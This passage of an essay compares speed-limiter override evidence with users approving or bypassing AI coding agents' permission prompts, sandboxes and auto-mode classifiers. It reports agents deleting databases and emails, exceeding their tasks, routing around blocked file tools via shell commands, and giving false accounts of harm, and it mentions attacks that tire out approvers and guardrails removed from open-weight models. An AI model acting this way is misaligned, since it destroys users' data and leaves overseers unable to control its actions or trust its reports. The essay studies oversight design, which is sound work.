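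Drivers used limiters much more when the limiter was on by default, although no trial directly compared having it on by default with having it off. AI companies could easily make that comparison. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Codex and Cursor turn on a sandbox by default, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot leave it to the user. None seems to have published how many of its users run a sandbox. Anthropic could also compare bypass use before and after it made auto mode the default in August 2026. It would be fairest to compare people who signed up shortly before the change with people who signed up shortly after.

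The road evidence that false alarms lead to deactivation is only suggestive. IOTA's *Regulatory gap affecting intelligent speed assist performance* (2026) reports Thatcham's concern that poor accuracy may lead some drivers to disengage speed assistance, but Thatcham measured accuracy, not disengagement. For AI, some users at least report turning on automatic approval to escape the prompts. Anthropic also reports that the company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. This is a customer story in a product announcement, but it fits the other reports. A prompt about a harmless command isn't quite the same kind of false alarm as a misread speed limit, because the software hasn't made a mistake, but it still interrupts someone who is doing nothing wrong.

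Auto mode could also produce false alarms. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. Whether it is depends on how many of the blocks were correct, which Anthropic doesn't report.

Drivers who sped more also tended to override their limiters more. The AI equivalent would be that people whose agents can do the most damage use bypass mode most, but nobody seems to have published figures on this. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but they aren't necessarily riskier users. They may be better at judging what is safe to approve, though they may also have access to a company's live database, which beginners usually don't.

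There is more evidence that people get less careful with experience. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, and a third of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues warn against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

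Experienced users also interrupt their agents more, and commentators disagree about how reassuring this is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as a sign that oversight changes form instead of disappearing. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says experienced users do not intervene much more often. The second, more cautious reading seems better for safety, because users' most common reasons for interrupting did not include stopping a dangerous action.

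Overriding fell over time in New York's fleet and in the Dutch trial, where someone was watching the log. Employers could supervise developers in a similar way. Anthropic lets administrators set the default mode for a whole organisation, and one customer, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. To test whether supervision reduces overriding, a company could review some teams' approvals but not others'. No company seems to have published such a comparison.

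### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A driver who overrides a limiter endangers himself as well as other people, which gives him some reason to be careful. Users of coding agents often have a similar reason, because the agent may delete their own work. But in 42% of the harmful cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the damage reached files outside the project, including passwords and other secrets. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists a case in which a Replit agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

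Chatbots can be further from the road case. Someone who gets a chatbot to help with a fraud has no reason to hold back for their own safety, because the victim is someone else. The usual arguments for an override are that the operator may face an emergency and will accept a limiter more readily if they can override it. Both are much weaker when the danger comes from the operator.

An AI bypass can also be copied. Suppose one user in a million removes the guardrail from an open-weight model and publishes the result, and 2% of the model's users switch to that copy. The share of users without a guardrail is then 20,000 times the share who removed one. The formula would need figures on how people use the copies, and a log of removals would be almost useless for it.

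Agents can also ask for permission far more often than a limiter cuts in. Drivers in the LAVIA trial used the kick-down about five to seven times an hour, while some agent users report hundreds of prompts in a session. Designers can reduce the number of prompts by letting commands run automatically inside a sandbox, which cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to an Anthropic finding cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*.

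Attackers may also exploit the volume of approval requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire out the person approving actions, or to show them a harmless-looking summary. Drivers face no such attackers. If these attacks become common, override rates from ordinary use will understate the danger, because attackers will choose moments when the user is least likely to look.

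Drivers decide to speed, but an AI agent proposes its own actions, which the user may never have wanted. The model itself contributed to 168 of the 290 incidents reported in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 76 it pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive, and in 50 it went beyond the task. In another 28, the user's instructions had dropped out of the agent's working memory during a long session. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes an agent called OpenClaw that deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta. She attributed this to the agent summarising its conversation history and losing her instruction to wait for approval. The incident would not have been recorded in an override log, because she hadn't overridden anything.

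An agent may also get round a block without the user's help. Salerno and colleagues note that agents are designed to look for another way after a user denies permission. In 77 of the reports about damaged or exposed files, the protection covered the agent's built-in file tools but not shell commands, so an agent that couldn't read a file with those tools could read it with a shell command. This problem doesn't arise with speed limiters, because a car doesn't look for another way to exceed its limit.

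Drivers also know what they are doing when they override. The speedometer shows their speed, and they can slow down if they change their minds. A prompt often doesn't tell the user what a command will do. In another example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a routine command to build a program also reads the key to the user's other computers, because one of the program's components is malicious.

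In the harmful cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the timing was known, but 40% of the cases with a known outcome still involved at least some damage that nobody could repair. These figures come from public reports, which probably over-represent serious damage.

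Unlike cars, software can undo some mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so the user can judge what the agent did to the files instead of guessing from a command. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. However, the same researchers designed the system and the tests, and no file system can undo the leak of a password. Where the system does work, a careless approval does much less harm, but the road trials don't show how people would behave with that protection.

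### For and against the analogy

The best argument for using evidence from other fields is that people get used to repeated warnings whatever machine gives them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* explains automatic approval using the psychological idea of decision fatigue and earlier computer security work on approval fatigue. Yan cites research finding that repeated privacy notices add up to a substantial burden, and work suggesting that additional prompts protect tired users less. If habit works in much the same way across these settings, AI users probably get used to warnings too. Hospital alerts are probably a closer match to AI guardrails than speed limiters are, because each alert concerns a different danger.

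The argument against applying the road evidence to AI is that the rules are different. A speed limit is a single number that applies to everyone on the road, and a car can measure whether the driver is breaking it, but whether an agent should delete a file depends on the task, the file and what the user meant. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes from its reports that fixed rules written in advance don't suit work that varies so much. Yan describes a similar finding by Michael and Roesner, who reviewed 21 proposals and five commercial agents. A permission granted in advance, they found, may not fit a later situation, and current systems often make users choose between repeated approval and an automatic check they can't inspect.

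This objection is strong where the guardrail has no clear rule to enforce. The automatic checkers that Yang and colleagues tested went wrong mainly because nobody had specified what was allowed, and studying how often users override them would do little to supply the missing rules. The objection is weaker for actions that are almost always wrong, such as sending passwords to a stranger, where a fixed block makes as much sense as a speed limit.

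The habit argument gives reason to expect behavior with AI to change in the same direction as on the road, for example with people approving prompts less carefully over time. It doesn't justify applying the road percentages to AI, because those are shares of distance driven with the limiter overridden, while the AI percentages are shares of prompts approved.

The analogy may also apply to fewer people as products change. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening that adapts to the risk of each action as the only approach claimed to offer both high security and little fatigue, and said no commercial product had adopted it. Auto mode, which is at least closely related to this approach, has since become the default in Claude Code. A user in auto mode no longer makes most of the decisions that a driver makes with an override button.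 The road evidence is most relevant to people who turn the classifier off, and nobody has measured their risk.
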